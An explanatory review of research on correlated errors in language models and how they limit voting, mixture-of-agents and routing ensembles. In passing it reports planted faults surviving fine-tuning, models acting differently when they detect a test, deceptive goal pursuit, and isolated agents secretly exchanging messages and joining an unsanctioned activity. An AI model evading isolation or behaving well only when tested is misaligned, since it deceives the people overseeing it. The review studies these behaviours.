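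To measure shared failures, the researchers ran each test five times per model and kept the comparisons in which at least one of two models was wrong. They counted how often both gave the same wrong answer, then subtracted the rate expected by chance, which accounts for some wrong options being more tempting than others. If two models each err 30% of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong in about 18% of these comparisons. If their wrong answers match half the time, the expected rate is about 9%. An observed rate of 20% would then give a score of (0.20 − 0.09)/(1 − 0.09) = 0.12. The calculation doesn't account for some questions being harder than others, so questions that are hard for both models can raise the score.

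The final step was to correlate each pair's ranking on distance with its ranking on shared failures, and average the result over the ten tests. A negative number means that models which differ more share fewer failures:

| How two models differ | Controlling for accuracy | Controlling for accuracy and the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Compression distance, adjusted by shuffling | −0.15 | −0.22 |
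| Difference in meaning | −0.02 | +0.16 |

Difference in meaning, the kind of measure *Artificial Hivemind* used, did not predict shared failures on its own. The +0.16 is not good evidence that difference in meaning makes shared failures more common, because the two measures are so highly correlated (0.79) that little variation in either remains after controlling for the other.

The correlation between compression distance and shared failures was small but consistently negative across all ten tests, although on six of them the 95% interval included zero. A correlation of −0.22 accounts for about 5% of the variation in rank that remains after the controls, so distance is a weak predictor of shared failures for any particular pair. The averages differ more noticeably, with a shared-failure score of 0.17 among the closest pairs and 0.09 among the most distant. The negative correlation also depends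 on the shuffling, since without it greater distance went with slightly more shared failures (+0.10).

Tieman and Markou describe their evidence as observational. They did not change how any model writes and then check whether its failures changed. A shared teacher might make two models write alike and fail alike, and the main analysis doesn't control for developer or training data. Training one of those models to arrange its answers differently could increase the compression distance without correcting any of its mistakes. Tieman and Markou also did not test whether an ensemble of distant models gives better answers.

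### Convergence of internal representations

A deeper explanation is that models come to organise information in the same way, whatever they were trained on. A model turns each word or image into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and similar things usually get similar lists. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that models' representations become more alike as the models grow, even when one model handles images and another handles text. It argued that models are approaching a shared statistical picture of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances.

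If two models both represent Catherine and Marie de' Medici very similarly, both may confuse them. But a shared picture of reality would also make models agree on correct answers, so the hypothesis that models share one doesn't by itself predict more shared mistakes.

Later tests have narrowed the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that size alone can make unrelated models look similar. Many common similarity scores rise when representations contain more numbers relative to the number of examples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. For models with 30 and 40 layers, the best match is chosen from 1,200 comparisons, some of which will be high by chance.

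To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the examples, so that a picture of a dog might be compared with a caption about a bridge, and repeated the calculation, including the search for the best match. They counted similarity as real only if it exceeded what shuffled examples usually produce. Most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement then disappeared. The remaining similarity was in which examples lie closest to each other, not in how far apart they are.

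*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement extends beyond close neighbours. The researchers joined all the examples in each model with the shortest possible network of links, then counted the links that two models shared. After the same correction, this overlap also rose with model capability, but the trend flattened when the lengths of the links had to match closely as well. Larger models therefore seem to agree increasingly on which things are related, but much less on exactly how similar they are. These studies compared representations, not answers, so whether similar representations lead to shared mistakes remains untested.

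### Why a model's ancestry is hard to trace

The strongest evidence is that one model can pass traits directly to another. Planted faults survive fine-tuning, distillation moved a student's habits towards its teacher's, and Claude 4 repeated false statements from Claude 3. Common training text and similar post-training are also plausible causes, but the evidence for them is weaker because models that share one usually share the other. Even the strong evidence shows only that a cause can operate, not how many of the mistakes shared by GPT and Claude, for example, come from each cause.

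To trace shared mistakes to their source, researchers would need to know what went into each model, but developers publish only part of this. Hong and colleagues recorded 1,161 models, datasets, websites and other ingredients across 15 model families. Some of these ingredients were nine steps removed from the finished model. In every family except Alpaca, an early Stanford model, at least one source was unnamed. Apple, for instance, reported distilling one of its models but did not name the teacher model.

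Developers themselves may not know every model that contributed to their training data. The research institute AI2 publishes unusually full records of its OLMo 3 models, and it avoided using Llama directly because of Llama's licence. But OLMo 3 trained on prompts from the OpenThoughts3 dataset, some of which came from another dataset, Big-Math, where Llama 3.1 had rewritten them. Someone who paired OLMo 3 with a Llama model as an independent check would have had to trace this connection through three sets of documents.

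A short list of known ancestors is not evidence that a model is independent of other models. Hong and colleagues found 681 ingredients for OLMo 3 and only 56 for Claude 4, largely because AI2 discloses far more than Anthropic does.

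## Voting over repeated answers from one model: which mistakes disappear and which become consistent

The simplest ensemble is a set of answers from one model to the same question, so all the answers share that model's systematic errors. Voting over them can remove only random error, so how much it helps depends on how much of the model's error is random.

Hägele and colleagues measured this for reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 models, all from 2025. The tasks included MMLU, the graduate-level science test GPQA, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected about 30 answers to each question. For MMLU and GPQA, they also varied the worked examples placed before the question, so their random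 error includes the effect of small changes to the prompt.

They then split each model's error into bias² and variance. Because they looked at one model at a time, their bias combines what the earlier three-part formula separates into shared and individual lean. They call the random share of the error error-incoherence:

error-incoherence = variance/(bias² + variance)

with each term summed over the questions. At 0, the model makes the same error on every run. At 1, its errors have no consistent direction. The measure is a share, so it can rise while a model improves. If bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance from 4 to 2, total error falls from 10 to 3, but error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

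### Longer reasoning, harder tasks and larger models

Error-incoherence was higher on questions that took more reasoning and on software repairs that took more actions. Models also reason longer on harder questions, so to control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more random.

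*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation. A short argument may support only one or two of the options, while longer arguments can support more. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. This matters for theories of how models fail, but less for deciding whether to take a vote, because under either explanation there is more random error for repeated voting to remove where the model reasons at length.

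The effect of model size is less clear. In larger Qwen3 models, error-incoherence was lower on easy MMLU questions and level or higher on the hardest ones, though the rise was noisy. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objected that the paper's abstract stresses cases where larger models were more incoherent, even though error-incoherence fell or did not change with size in most experiments. One of the paper's authors replied under the post that incoherence has a complex relationship with model intelligence and an "extremely robust" one with task length.

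On the hardest questions, the Qwen3 models' bias fell at least as fast as their variance. These results don't support the idea that better models lose their random errors first and keep the systematic ones.

### Ensembles of up to 32 answers

To test ensembles, Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question. Each answer gave a probability for every option instead of a single letter, and an ensemble of size E averaged E of these answers. For each size, they formed ten ensembles with no answers in common, so the largest had 32 members. Differences among the ten ensembles gave the variance, and the distance between their average and the correct answer gave the bias.

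Variance fell in proportion to 1/E, where E is the number of answers in the ensemble, and bias did not change. The ensembles' errors were therefore smaller and more consistent than those of single answers. If half of a single answer's error were variance, an ensemble of 32 would remove 48% of the total error, and variance would make up 3% of what was left.

Theory predicts this for any average of independent samples, so the experiment is mainly a check that the theory applies to a real model. The researchers measured error with the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others). A score of 0 is perfect, and 2 means complete certainty in a wrong option. With another error measure, bias fell slightly as ensembles grew, which the researchers attribute to their adjustment to avoid probabilities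 of zero.

### How a vote turns a lean into near certainty

A vote behaves differently from an average of probabilities. Suppose the right answer to a question is A, but a model answers B 45% of the time, A 35% of the time, and C and D 10% of the time each. The most common answer wins, whether or not it has a majority, and a coin flip settles ties:

| Answers in the vote | B wins (wrong) | A wins (right) |
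|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 35% |
| 25 | 71% | 29% |
| 100 | 87% | 13% |
| 400 | 99% | 1% |

A large vote is almost never right here, even though a single answer has a fair chance of being right. If the model instead favours A by 45% to 35%, the two columns swap and a large vote is almost always right.

On a test with half its questions of each kind, a single answer would be right 40% of the time, and a vote of either 25 or 400 answers would be right 50% of the time. The extra 375 answers make the result more repeatable but not more accurate, so anyone who checks the vote by repeating it will get the same wrong answers.

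The Brier score shows how this fits with the o4-mini experiment:

| The model's lean | One answer | Average of many answers | Winner of a large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards B (wrong) | 1.30 | 0.65 | 2.00 |
| Towards A (right) | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

Averaging removes the variance but leaves the bias unchanged, at 0.65 or 0.45. Reporting only the winning answer raises the bias to 2 or lowers it to 0. The flat bias that Hägele and colleagues found therefore applies to ensembles that keep the probabilities. An ensemble that reports its vote count also keeps some information about the probabilities, because a 45 to 35 vote shows that the model was unsure.

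The vote count does not reveal the error when the model chooses B every time. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an article on systems of AI agents, calls this kind of failure "monoculture collapse". Agents built on one model have the same blind spots, so an unusual case or a malicious prompt can make all of them fail at once, and the failure looks like corroboration to an operator. The institute advises treating unanimity on ambiguous or novel questions as a possible warning sign. However, the evidence it cites is the survey by Kim and colleagues, which compared different models rather than copies of one.

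### How much voting gains in practice

Fortuna and Bertalanič combined up to 30 answers from the same model, using 13 open-weight models with 3 to 20 billion parameters and five tests of mathematics, knowledge and science. With each answer scored as right or wrong, the correlation between two answers from the same model ranged from 0.53 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. At 0.78, Kish's formula gives fewer than 1.3 effective votes, however many answers are combined.

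Voting over 30 answers instead of two raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 1.3 percentage points, depending on the test. Yet the right answer was often among the 30. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, a single answer was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 was right on 54% of the problems.

For two-option questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič prove a limit on what voting can gain. Let p be the model's chance of being right on a particular question. By Condorcet's theorem, a very large vote changes accuracy on that question by the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is never more than 2p(1 − p). Averaging this over all questions, with p̄ as the average accuracy, gives

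largest possible change from voting = 2p̄(1 − p̄)(1 − ρ)

With an average accuracy of 50% and a correlation of 0.78, voting can raise accuracy by at most 11 percentage points, and it could also lower it by that much. The models' predicted gains averaged only 11% to 21% of this limit, depending on the test.

A vote over many samples returns the model's most common answer, whether it is right or wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič used up to 90 samples to estimate how often each model gave each answer, then predicted the accuracy of votes of every size from these frequencies. The predictions were off by half a percentage point on average, so the frequencies explain almost all of the votes' accuracy.

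The right answer can win with much less than half of the votes. Suppose a model solves an open-ended problem 30% of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. A vote over many answers will almost always be right. If the model instead gives the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the vote will almost always be wrong, even though the model is still right 30% of the time.

Making the answers more varied does not necessarily improve the vote. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.2 to 1.0, the correlation between its answers fell and a set of 30 attempts more often included the right answer. But the vote was no more accurate, because the extra variety was spread over wrong answers.

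Voting helped more when models reasoned before answering. The prompts asked for the answer before any explanation, but two of the models reasoned first anyway. Their repeated answers had a correlation of 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the others, and voting over 30 answers raised their accuracy by 7.2 and 2.8 points. It changed the accuracy of the other 11 models by at most 1 point in either direction. This fits the finding that long reasoning makes more of the error random. Current models usually reason before answering, so voting can probably help them more than the results for the other 11 indicate. But if reasoning also makes a model's wrong answers more alike, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found, a vote is more likely to choose one of them.

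### Agents that act

Hägele and colleagues consider ensembling impractical for agents, which can seldom undo an action. Sending a payment 32 times, unlike asking a question 32 times, has side effects. Random errors also build up over a long task unless something corrects them, because each step starts where the previous one ended.

An agent's owner can still use voting by collecting several proposed actions before each step and carrying out the most common one. If an agent errs on 1% of steps and any error ruins the task, it will fail on 63% of 100-step tasks. Voting among three proposals at every step cuts this to about 3% if the errors are entirely random, but only to about 40% if half of them are systematic. Voting at every step also triples the number of proposals, and it works only when the proposals are similar enough to count as the same action.

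### Copies that work together

The answers in a vote are independent once the question is fixed, because no copy of the model has access to another's answer. Agents that work together lose this independence. In another part of their study, Fortuna and Bertalanič let agents read their teammates' answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, five-agent teams' accuracy rose from 34% to 62%. But agents gained as much from one teammate as from 29, and much of the improvement probably came from the chance to reason before answering again, though the study did not include an agent that revised alone for comparison.

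Larger teams then did slightly worse, with teams of 30 scoring one point lower than teams of five on GSM8K. Fortuna and Bertalanič think that when several agents make the same mistake partway through a problem, the others may adopt it.

Dividing up the work can create another kind of dependence. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model. In the team, a manager split the job into eight parts and gave each to a different coder. The coders shared files but could not message one another.

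One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The researchers had made these goals incompatible. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost an average of $1,445. Every program therefore had to exceed the cost limit or let more patients die than the 95% target allowed.

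The other job was a news recommender that had to attract views without spreading misinformation, when most of the popular articles were misinformation. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught in the first job and the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation in the second. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model:

| Claude model | Sepsis: team's score minus single agent's | News: team's score minus single agent's |
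|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one task and the smallest on the other. Testing a model alone, or in a team on a single task, would not have predicted how its teams behaved on other tasks.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team. Adjusting for these three behaviours reduced the difference to 4 points, so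 they statistically account for 84% of the gap. The researchers did not experimentally control the behaviours, so this does not show that they caused the gap.

On the news task, the same behaviours account for only 16% of the gap. Agents in the ordinary teams noticed harm in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task, so they had few chances to ignore it.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat did not reliably close it either. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and to make one coder the safety lead, with authority to change any file. On the sepsis task, teams with both caught 32 percentage points more of the cases than ordinary teams, and also did better than single agents.

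This kind of failure does not appear in the model's separate answers. Copies that each had the whole job would often have tested the finished program, but nine copies with one part each can all leave the test out. Staying within an assigned part is usually sensible, but here it produced the same omission across the team. Adding more coders would not fix this, because the omission comes from how the work is divided. The study used only Claude models and never mixed different models within a team, so it can't show whether a varied team would have done better.

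Communication between agents can also spread misbehaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents a case in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages. Many were copies of the same few OpenAI models, and about 700 of the 1,200 joined the same unsanctioned activity.

### A consistent error is not yet a goal

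Hägele and colleagues link consistent failure to the pursuit of a wrong goal, but the inference from a wrong goal to consistent failure is stronger than the reverse. The author who replied under RobertM's post argued that a deceptive model with its own goal would consistently bring about an unwanted outcome, so its failures would be mostly bias. But a model can also be consistently wrong without pursuing a goal. A chatbot that recommends walking to the car wash in ten runs out of ten makes the same mistake each time without aiming to discourage driving. RobertM gives the example of a broken model that produces the same answer to every question and therefore has zero error-incoherence.

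RobertM also separates errors caused by a lack of ability from errors caused by a tendency to do the wrong thing. In one of the paper's experiments, Hägele and colleagues trained very small models to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced their bias faster than their variance. The smallest models ended up far from the target because they could no longer follow the path, so their distance from it is no evidence that they had learned to move towards a different point.

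To find out whether a model is pursuing a goal, researchers would have to change the circumstances and see whether it changes its actions to reach the same result. Asking the same question repeatedly can't show this. Pursuit of a goal might look like random error, because an agent that reaches the same result in different ways produces different text and actions each time. A model that behaves well whenever it classifies a prompt as a likely test would also leave few errors to analyse.

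RobertM asks whether a model whose small remaining error is almost all variance should reassure anyone. The paper's author replies that this would be a much better position, since any bad behaviour would be less consistent from one run to the next. That advantage is weaker for an ensemble. Voting usually reduces the number of failures, but it also removes the inconsistency that would help people notice the remaining ones by asking again.

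Hägele and colleagues treat badly chosen training objectives as a separate danger. They divide bias into two parts, the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. They believe the second gap was not significant in their tests. Where it is significant, they worry that it will come to dominate, because greater capability shrinks both the variance and the first gap but does not correct the objective. In their summary for a wider audience, they warn that "coherent pursuit of poorly chosen goals that we trained for" is still a problem.

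For example, a company might want its customer service agent to solve customers' problems, but train it to close as many requests as possible. A more capable agent would be better at closing requests, including unsolved ones. If the company then asked 32 copies of the agent to vote on whether to close an unsolved request, they could all vote to close it.

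## Experiments that mix different models: mixture-of-agents, voting and routing

If 32 copies of one model all vote to close an unsolved request, adding another copy will not change the result, but adding a different model might. Several experiments have measured how much different models add. The fairest baseline is the ensemble's best member, asked once or several times, because anyone who can pay for six models can usually pay for six answers from the best one.

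### How a mixture-of-agents works

The best-known method of merging answers is the mixture-of-agents (MoA), which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*. It works in four steps:

1. Several models, called proposers, answer the question separately.
2. A program puts their answers into one prompt, together with the question. The prompt asks for a single high-quality answer, warns that some of the information may be wrong, and says not to simply copy the proposals.
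3. Each model in a second layer answers this prompt. Further layers can do the same with the answers from the layer before.
4. In the last layer, one model, the aggregator, writes the final answer.

The main version had three layers of six open-weight models, with Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B-Chat as the final aggregator. Wang and colleagues tested it on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 everyday instructions. A grader based on GPT-4 compares each answer with one from an earlier GPT-4 model, and the win rate is adjusted for length because graders tend to prefer long answers. The mixture's win rate was 65.1%, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni and 51.3% for the best of the six models alone. The win rate measures the grader's preference rather than correctness. All these models are now very old.

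The aggregator model scored clearly lower when it had to choose one of the proposals instead of writing a new answer, so as an aggregator it did more than pick the best proposal.

Wang and colleagues tested whether variety mattered by comparing six different proposers with six answers from one model, using two layers. The different proposers scored 61.3% and the repeated model 56.7%, which suggests that variety helps. But another table in the paper gives the score with each model as the proposer. Qwen1.5-110B has the same 56.7% there, so it was apparently the repeated model. WizardLM-8x22B, another of the six, scored 63.8%, higher than the six-model mixture, so the result depended on which model they repeated.

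### One good proposer or six different ones

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared mixing different models with sampling one model repeatedly. Its method, Self-MoA, uses the same prompt but draws every proposal from the strongest model. When Qwen1.5-110B combined six answers from WizardLM, Self-MoA scored 65.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 59.1% for a two-layer mixture of the six original models. Wang and colleagues had reported 61.3% for what appears to be the same mixture, so the advantage is roughly 4 to 7 points, depending on which baseline score is used.

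The other five models scored 25% to 44% alone, compared with 53% for WizardLM, so most of the mixture's proposals came from weaker models. Self-MoA also used two models here, because Qwen merged WizardLM's answers. The experiment therefore shows that one good proposer can be better than six unequal ones, but not that a second model is useless.

Li and colleagues then chose three small models, one for general use, one for programming and one for mathematics. They tried 13 mixtures, each made of six proposals, on three tests: a corrected version of MMLU, a test of understanding computer code called CRUX, and a set of competition problems called MATH. The general model aggregated the proposals in every mixture.

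| Accuracy | MMLU | CRUX | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model for the task, one answer | 66.2% | 49.5% | 69.6% |
| Best of the 13 mixtures | 68.9% | 47.0% | 67.6% |
| Six answers from the best model, general model aggregates | 69.0% | 50.8% | 68.4% |
| Six answers from the best model, which also aggregates | 69.0% | 52.6% | 69.8% |

Self-MoA beat all 13 mixtures on every test. On code and mathematics, every mixture was also worse than a single answer from the specialist. Even Self-MoA did worse than a single answer on mathematics when the general model was the aggregator, presumably because that model sometimes replaced correct answers with wrong ones.

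Picking the best model for each task requires knowing what kind of question is coming. Li and colleagues also treated the three tests as one mixed stream and ran Self-MoA with the model that had the best overall average. Two of the mixtures beat it, by 0.17 and 0.35 points. Using the right specialist for each test would have added about 3 points, far more than combining different models' answers did.

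### Quality and diversity

More than 200 runs with different mixtures and temperatures allowed Li and colleagues to estimate how much quality and diversity each contribute. They defined quality as the proposers' average accuracy, and measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct answers a set effectively contains. They then fitted the formula

accuracy of the MoA = α × quality + β × diversity + a constant

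with quality and diversity in standard deviations. (This β is a regression coefficient, not the all-wrong rate.)

| Test | One standard deviation more quality | One standard deviation more diversity |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +2.6 points | +1.8 points |
| CRUX | +4.5 points | +1.4 points |
| MATH | +4.7 points | +2.8 points |

Diversity helped on every test, but quality helped more. How much more depends on the models in the experiment. Their accuracy on CRUX ranged from 28% to 50%, so mixing them could lower quality a lot. Among equally good models, only diversity could make a difference.

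Two smaller experiments came closer to that situation. In the first, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B each scored about 66% on MMLU. With Qwen as the aggregator, combining three proposals from each model led to 70.7%, higher than with six Qwen proposals (69.0%) but lower than with six Llama proposals (71.3%). In the second, Li and colleagues merged 30 answers from Qwen and then added answers from another model. Adding Llama raised accuracy by about 2 points, while adding the programming model, which was 5 points weaker than Qwen, lowered it by more than 1.5 points.

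### What weak members cost

Weak members can make a majority vote less accurate than its strongest member. Suppose one model is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions, two others are right on 60%, and all their errors are independent. The two weaker models outvote the strong one when it is right on 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 14.4% of questions, and correct it when it is wrong on only 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 3.6%. The majority is therefore right on about 79% of questions, about 11 points fewer than the strong model alone.

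In general, if the strong model has accuracy a and the other two have accuracy p, the vote beats the strong model only if

(p/(1 − p))² > a/(1 − a)

When three models make independent errors and one is right 90% of the time, a majority vote beats that model alone only if the other two are each right more than 75% of the time. If their errors overlap, they must be more accurate still. For example, if the other two are each right 75% of the time but both err on 12.5% of questions, instead of the 6.25% that independence implies, the vote's accuracy falls from 90% to 85%.

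Weighting the votes can prevent most of this damage. If errors are independent, the best weight for each model is the logarithm of its odds of being right. A model with 90% accuracy gets a weight of 2.2 and one with 60% gets 0.4, so two of the weaker models can't outvote the stronger one.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) tried this in *Wavering Oracles* with seven older models on 555 four-option questions. They estimated each model's reliability in each subject from other questions, leaving out any that shared a template with the one being answered. The models' accuracies ranged from 63% to 95%.

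| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best single model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 95.3% |
| Equal vote, with ties counted as errors | 88.6% |
| Weighted vote | 96.2% |
| Oracle | 99.8% |

Nee and colleagues emphasise that weighting the votes recovered about two-thirds of the gap between the equal vote and the oracle. Most of that recovery only made up for the equal vote scoring below Gemini alone. The weighted vote of all seven models beat Gemini by 0.9 points, or about five questions.

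### Questions that 67 models all missed

The broadest recent test of mixed ensembles is Chen's study from June 2026. It covers 67 models from 21 providers, from small open-weight models to the leading ones of the time, such as GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Chen left out versions sold specifically as reasoning models, so the results may not apply to them. Since no method of selecting among the members' answers can be right when all of them are wrong, he counted how often that happened:

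| Test | Models | Questions that every model missed | All-wrong rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, competition mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% (3.0–8.1%) |
| MATH-Hard, harder problems | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% (2.3–7.3%) |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% (2.6–17.6%) |
| GPQA science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% (6.2–22.0%) |
| GPQA science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% (0–3%) |

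On MATH-500, the 2.5-fold excess over the copula's prediction was absent for pairs of models, by construction, and grew steadily as he drew larger random groups from the pool. Using each pair's own correlation instead of one average raised the prediction only from 2.1% to 2.3%. Pairwise figures may therefore be good enough for an ensemble of three models but too optimistic for a very large one.

Some of the 17 failures may be errors in the grading or the answer key. The best single model scored only 83.6%, which is low for MATH-500, a test that leading models had nearly solved by 2025. Chen checked the programming problems more carefully, keeping only those where his grader accepted a known correct solution, but there were only five that none of the 18 models solved.

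The two GPQA rows show the effect of answer options discussed earlier. The exact free-response rate depends on how many of the five AI judges must approve an answer. Chen required a majority, which left 10 questions that every model got wrong. Requiring only one judge would have left 3, and requiring all five would have left 19.

### Routers and cascades

In principle, a router could gain a lot by sending each question to the right model. On 480 questions from a mix of fairly easy tests, the best of 15 models, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 92.3%, while an oracle that always chose the right model would have scored 96.7%. The possible gain was 4.4 points (95% interval 2.7 to 6.2). On a harder test it was 12 points (interval 7.5 to 15.5).

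Chen tried four routers on the easier mixture:

| Router | Share of the possible gain captured |
|---|---|
| Simple statistical model based on the words in the question | 9% |
| More powerful statistical model that predicts whether each model will be right | −9% |
| Statistical model that predicts the best model directly | −127% |
| GPT-5-mini, with a description of each model's strengths | 0% |

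A negative figure means always using the best model would have been better. The 95% interval for the first router runs from −67% to 50%, so its small gain may be due to chance. GPT-5-mini sent every question to the model with the best overall score.

Chen's explanation is that when strong models disagree, a router can learn little from the question about which one will be right. But he had only a few hundred questions for training and testing, and he did not test routers on the full pool of 67 models. A company with millions of graded requests might do better, especially if its models had clear specialties, like the three in Li and colleagues' experiment.

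The oracle score also overstates the possible gain, because an oracle gets credit for lucky guesses, as it did on the Colombian-law questions. On multiple-choice GPQA, the best of 52 models scored 84.6% and the oracle scored 100%, but lucky guesses could account for much of that gap.

A cascade has more information than a router because it picks a model after some answers are already available. Chen had the cheap model GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and passed the question to Claude Opus 4.8 when the five answers differed too much. Voting among GPT-5-nano's answers was right 75% of the time, compared with 92% for Opus alone. At the same cost, the cascade was 11.4 points more accurate than a system that passed on questions at random. This kind of cascade can save money, but it doesn't pass on questions when the cheap model makes the same mistake all five times.

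### Votes among unequal and equal models

Chen also formed all 455 groups of three from the 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On average, the vote was 10 points less accurate on the harder test and 2 points less accurate on the easier one. An equally weighted vote on Colombian law also did worse than its strongest member. Among Chen's groups, those whose errors overlapped less seemed to do somewhat better, but the trend was not statistically significant.

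The result changed when he used six models of similar quality, which scored between 74% and 86.5% on the harder test. He compared mixed groups of these models with repeated answers from the best one. The average correlation between errors was 0.42 for different models and 0.80 for repeated answers. By Kish's formula, three mixed answers equal about 1.6 independent votes, and three repeated answers equal about 1.15.

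With three answers on each side, the mixed ensemble was 2.7 points more accurate on average. Chen repeated the comparison with 60 random splits of the data, and the mixed ensemble was more accurate every time, by 1 to 5 points. The result therefore does not depend on one lucky split, but the 60 comparisons are not separate experiments because they reuse the same data. On MATH-500, where the models' errors were more correlated, the advantage was 2 points and not statistically significant. Chen describes the benefit of mixing equally good models as supported in one setting but not established.

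Even in the favourable setting, the gain is modest, and smaller than the average loss from mixing unequal models on the same test. Someone who mixes models without measuring their accuracy therefore risks losing more than they are likely to gain.

### Choosing models whose errors differ

If models made independent errors, the best five-model ensemble would contain the five most accurate models. Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026) prove this for true-or-false questions in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*. Any benefit from choosing a less accurate model must therefore come from how the models' errors overlap.

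Their method starts with the most accurate model, then repeatedly adds the model whose answers give the most new information about the correct answer, given the answers of the models already chosen. A model that is accurate but nearly always agrees with the others adds little, and so does one that disagrees because its answers are poor. To combine the models' answers, the method looks up which correct answer most often went with the same pattern of answers in a set of graded questions.

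Turkmen and colleagues tested 12 models on medical exam questions rewritten as true-or-false statements. The five most accurate models, four of them from OpenAI, had a combined error rate of 17.0%. The researchers' own selection method, which chose models from four developers, lowered this to 16.3%. A rule that put more emphasis on avoiding agreement between models did worst, at about 17.3%, because it brought in weak models. GPT-5-chat, the most accurate model, had an error rate of about 16.9% alone, so combining the top five did not improve on it, and the best selection did so by only about half a percentage point.

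The same study gives a formula for how far large ensembles can go. If every model has accuracy a and the hidden correlation between any two models is ρ, as in the Gaussian copula, then the lowest possible error rate for an unlimited number of models is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − a)/√ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On the medical questions, the correlation was about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 between families. For models that are each 80% accurate, the formula gives a minimum error rate of about 17% at a correlation of 0.75 and 10% at 0.45. So changing developer can matter more than adding models. Both figures are probably too low for large ensembles, since Chen found that the copula underestimates how often many models fail together. Turkmen and colleagues found that it fitted their data well, but they had only 12 models, and a small group is where Chen's discrepancy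 is smallest.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger benefit from mixing in *Mixture of Complementary Agents for Robust LLM Ensemble*. They combined eight models with five prompts each to get 40 possible proposers, and usually passed five proposals to an aggregator. Their most successful method adds proposers one at a time, choosing the model that most improves the aggregator's accuracy on 400 graded questions. The tests were competition mathematics (AIME), yes-or-no questions about cause and effect (CLadder) and the general knowledge test MMLU-Pro:

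| Choice of proposals | AIME | CLadder | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five from the most accurate model | 34.9% | 78.6% | 72.2% |
| Five that disagree most, above a minimum accuracy | 48.3% | 74.2% | 68.3% |
| Five that help the aggregator most | 65.4% | 81.2% | 73.8% |
| All 40 | 65.8% | 80.1% | 72.4% |

On AIME, mixing nearly doubled the accuracy, but several features of the test favoured mixing. The original problems have no answer options, so Zhang and colleagues added four random whole numbers as wrong options, which are unlikely to match a mistake that several models would naturally make. They also turned off step-by-step reasoning and used a fairly weak model, Aya, as the aggregator. On the other two tests, mixing beat one repeated model by only 1.6 to 2.6 points. Selecting the proposers took 16,000 calls to the aggregator, and on AIME it gave no improvement over giving the aggregator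 all 40 proposals.

### The aggregator's own mistakes

Zhang and colleagues argue that accuracy and disagreement are not enough to choose proposers by, because a proposer's value also depends on the aggregator. In their extreme example, there are three yes-or-no clues, and the correct answer is "yes" exactly when an odd number of them are "yes". Two proposers have one clue each, and the aggregator has the third. Each proposer's clue alone gives no information about the answer, but an aggregator that combines all three clues is always right. Real models are not this tidy, but the example shows why testing proposers one by one can miss the best team.

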